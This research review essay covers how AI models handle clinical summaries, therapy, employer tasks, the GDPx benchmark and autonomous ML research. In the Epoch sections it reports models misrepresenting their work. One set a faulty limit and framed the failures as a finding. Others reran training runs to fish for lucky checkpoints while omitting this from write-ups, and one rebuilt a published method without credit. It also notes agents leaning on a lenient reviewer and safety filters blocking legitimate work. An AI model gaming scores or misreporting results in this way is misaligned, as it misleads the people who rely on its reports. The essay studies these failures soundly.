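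Writing up somebody else's diagnosis also takes judgment. A colleague may order another test after reading "possible pneumonia" but start treatment after reading "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty in 1,200 clinical documents, using five levels of strength. When three models summarised or revised such text, they often kept fewer than half of the original expressions. A substitute of equal strength would do no harm, but the models also had trouble telling neighbouring levels apart. The resulting note may read more smoothly than the original but overstate what the doctor knew.

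In therapy, the words are much of the treatment, so a warm and attentive manner is part of a therapist's competence. But a therapist must also sometimes challenge a patient's belief or recognise danger in an ordinary-sounding request. Researchers can test whether a chatbot does this by sending it a message to which a helpful, agreeable reply would be wrong.

The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* describes a study that tested language models and therapy chatbots, including a "Licensed CBT Therapist" character on Character.AI. Some replies stigmatised mental illness, mishandled psychiatric emergencies, encouraged delusions or enabled suicidal thinking. The essay is evidence that these failures happen, but it gives no failure rates or scores for human therapists, so readers can't tell from it how common the failures are or whether newer models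 have fewer. Meanwhile, in a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 39% of psychologists reported that patients were using AI to diagnose themselves.

### Work to an employer's standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether models could do the jobs of Epoch AI's own staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning. They had about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had handed it in.

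In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. It worded the finding as a competent researcher would, so only someone who checked the setup would know that the badly chosen limit had caused the failures.

Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. But they also had to remove one task, the production of a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, Epoch tested a further group of six models that included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

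The research firm SemiAnalysis chose harder tasks for its benchmark, GDPx. The firm and 14 specialist partners prepared 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The best score was 12% when the benchmark came out on 1 November.

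These scores understate what the models can do. Safety filters blocked some of the work in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and the legal and financial tasks normally earn either full marks or nothing. If a contract contains 20 problems and a model has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it will find all 20 only 36% of the time. All-or-nothing marking is fair if one missed clause can ruin the client, but it gives a nearly complete review the same score as a useless one. The headline scores also cover all 11 fields, so they are a poor measure of legal work in particular.

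### Research that the agents couldn't finish

Kirgis and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons of research skill and research judgment. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its usual data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

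| | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the human authors had started with.

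The agents failed at deciding what to do next. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such method worked. One reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

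A separate copy of the model also reviewed each draft as a conference referee would. It never recommended acceptance, and its complaints overlapped heavily with those of the human reviewers. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Honest caveats are useful and part of a scientist's register, but here the agents added them instead of running a better experiment. One author found the result so "heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

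The agents had real technical skill but wrote badly, so this case doesn't quite fit the pattern of polished writing hiding a lack of competence. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. The agents lacked the judgment to see that an approach had failed while there was still time to try another.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the problems recurred, although this agent used up its budget in about two days instead of leaving it unspent.

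Epoch AI set a narrower task with a numerical target. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe asking two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

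Sol initially appeared to achieve 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. After Epoch adjusted for that and excluded improvements that broke the rules, 15% remained, and most of that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average by luck alone. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described their techniques in detail, as a good paper would, though the techniques had very little effect.

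Newer models were probably trained on the human paper, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published technique, without acknowledging that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several disappointing experiments. Having the idea is therefore only part of the difficulty.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents had misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. The agents dropped appealing claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in both studies, reported a negative result honestly in this one but inflated its results in Epoch's. The setups differed in many ways, including that Epoch gave the model a score to beat.

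A third test is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research problems in November. The models had 12 hours for each problem and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

### Whether checkable rewards explain the pattern

Models are now strongest in mathematics and programming, where a program can mark their answers and developers train them heavily. They are weaker at choosing an experiment, writing for a particular reader or knowing when to start again. The heavy training may have closed the gap where it applies and left it open elsewhere. Verma says that preference training teaches a model taste, as scored by a learned judge, while training with checkable rewards teaches it judgment, as scored by a program.

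Some evidence supports the explanation. Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate and less misleading when they were rewarded for true correctness. That experiment changed the reward and kept the task the same, which none of the studies of current models did. Kan and colleagues describe OpenAI's newest models as the most capable on GDPx and "extremely unpleasant to work with", and attribute this to very heavy training with rewards and to poor example answers. They are guessing about the cause, but these models would be an example of competence improving faster than manner.

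Other evidence doesn't fit the checkability explanation. A program could score Epoch's training task, but the models still failed at it. Overall scores on GDPx are low, even though it includes software engineering and chip design, where much of the work is checkable. Models now make basic charts well enough for Epoch to use them, although whether a chart is acceptable depends partly on taste. Length and novelty may matter as much as checkability. Open-ended work usually takes days, depends on background that nobody has written down, and gives little feedback until the end, so a model might struggle with it even if every result could be checked.

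A checkable reward can also improve while the work gets worse. In one of Verma's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When Fable 5 and Sol reran their experiments, they found a similar weakness in the score, which could not distinguish a better method from a lucky run. So a check narrows the gap only to the extent that passing it requires the skill the developer wants.

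Developers could extend this kind of training to open-ended work by using a model as the judge. The referees in Kirgis and colleagues' study identified many of the right problems, and the researchers suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive rapid progress. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so nobody knows whether the referees would have recognised a good one. The agents also had access to a more lenient outside reviewer. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A model trained with that reviewer as its judge could earn its reward without writing a paper worth publishing.
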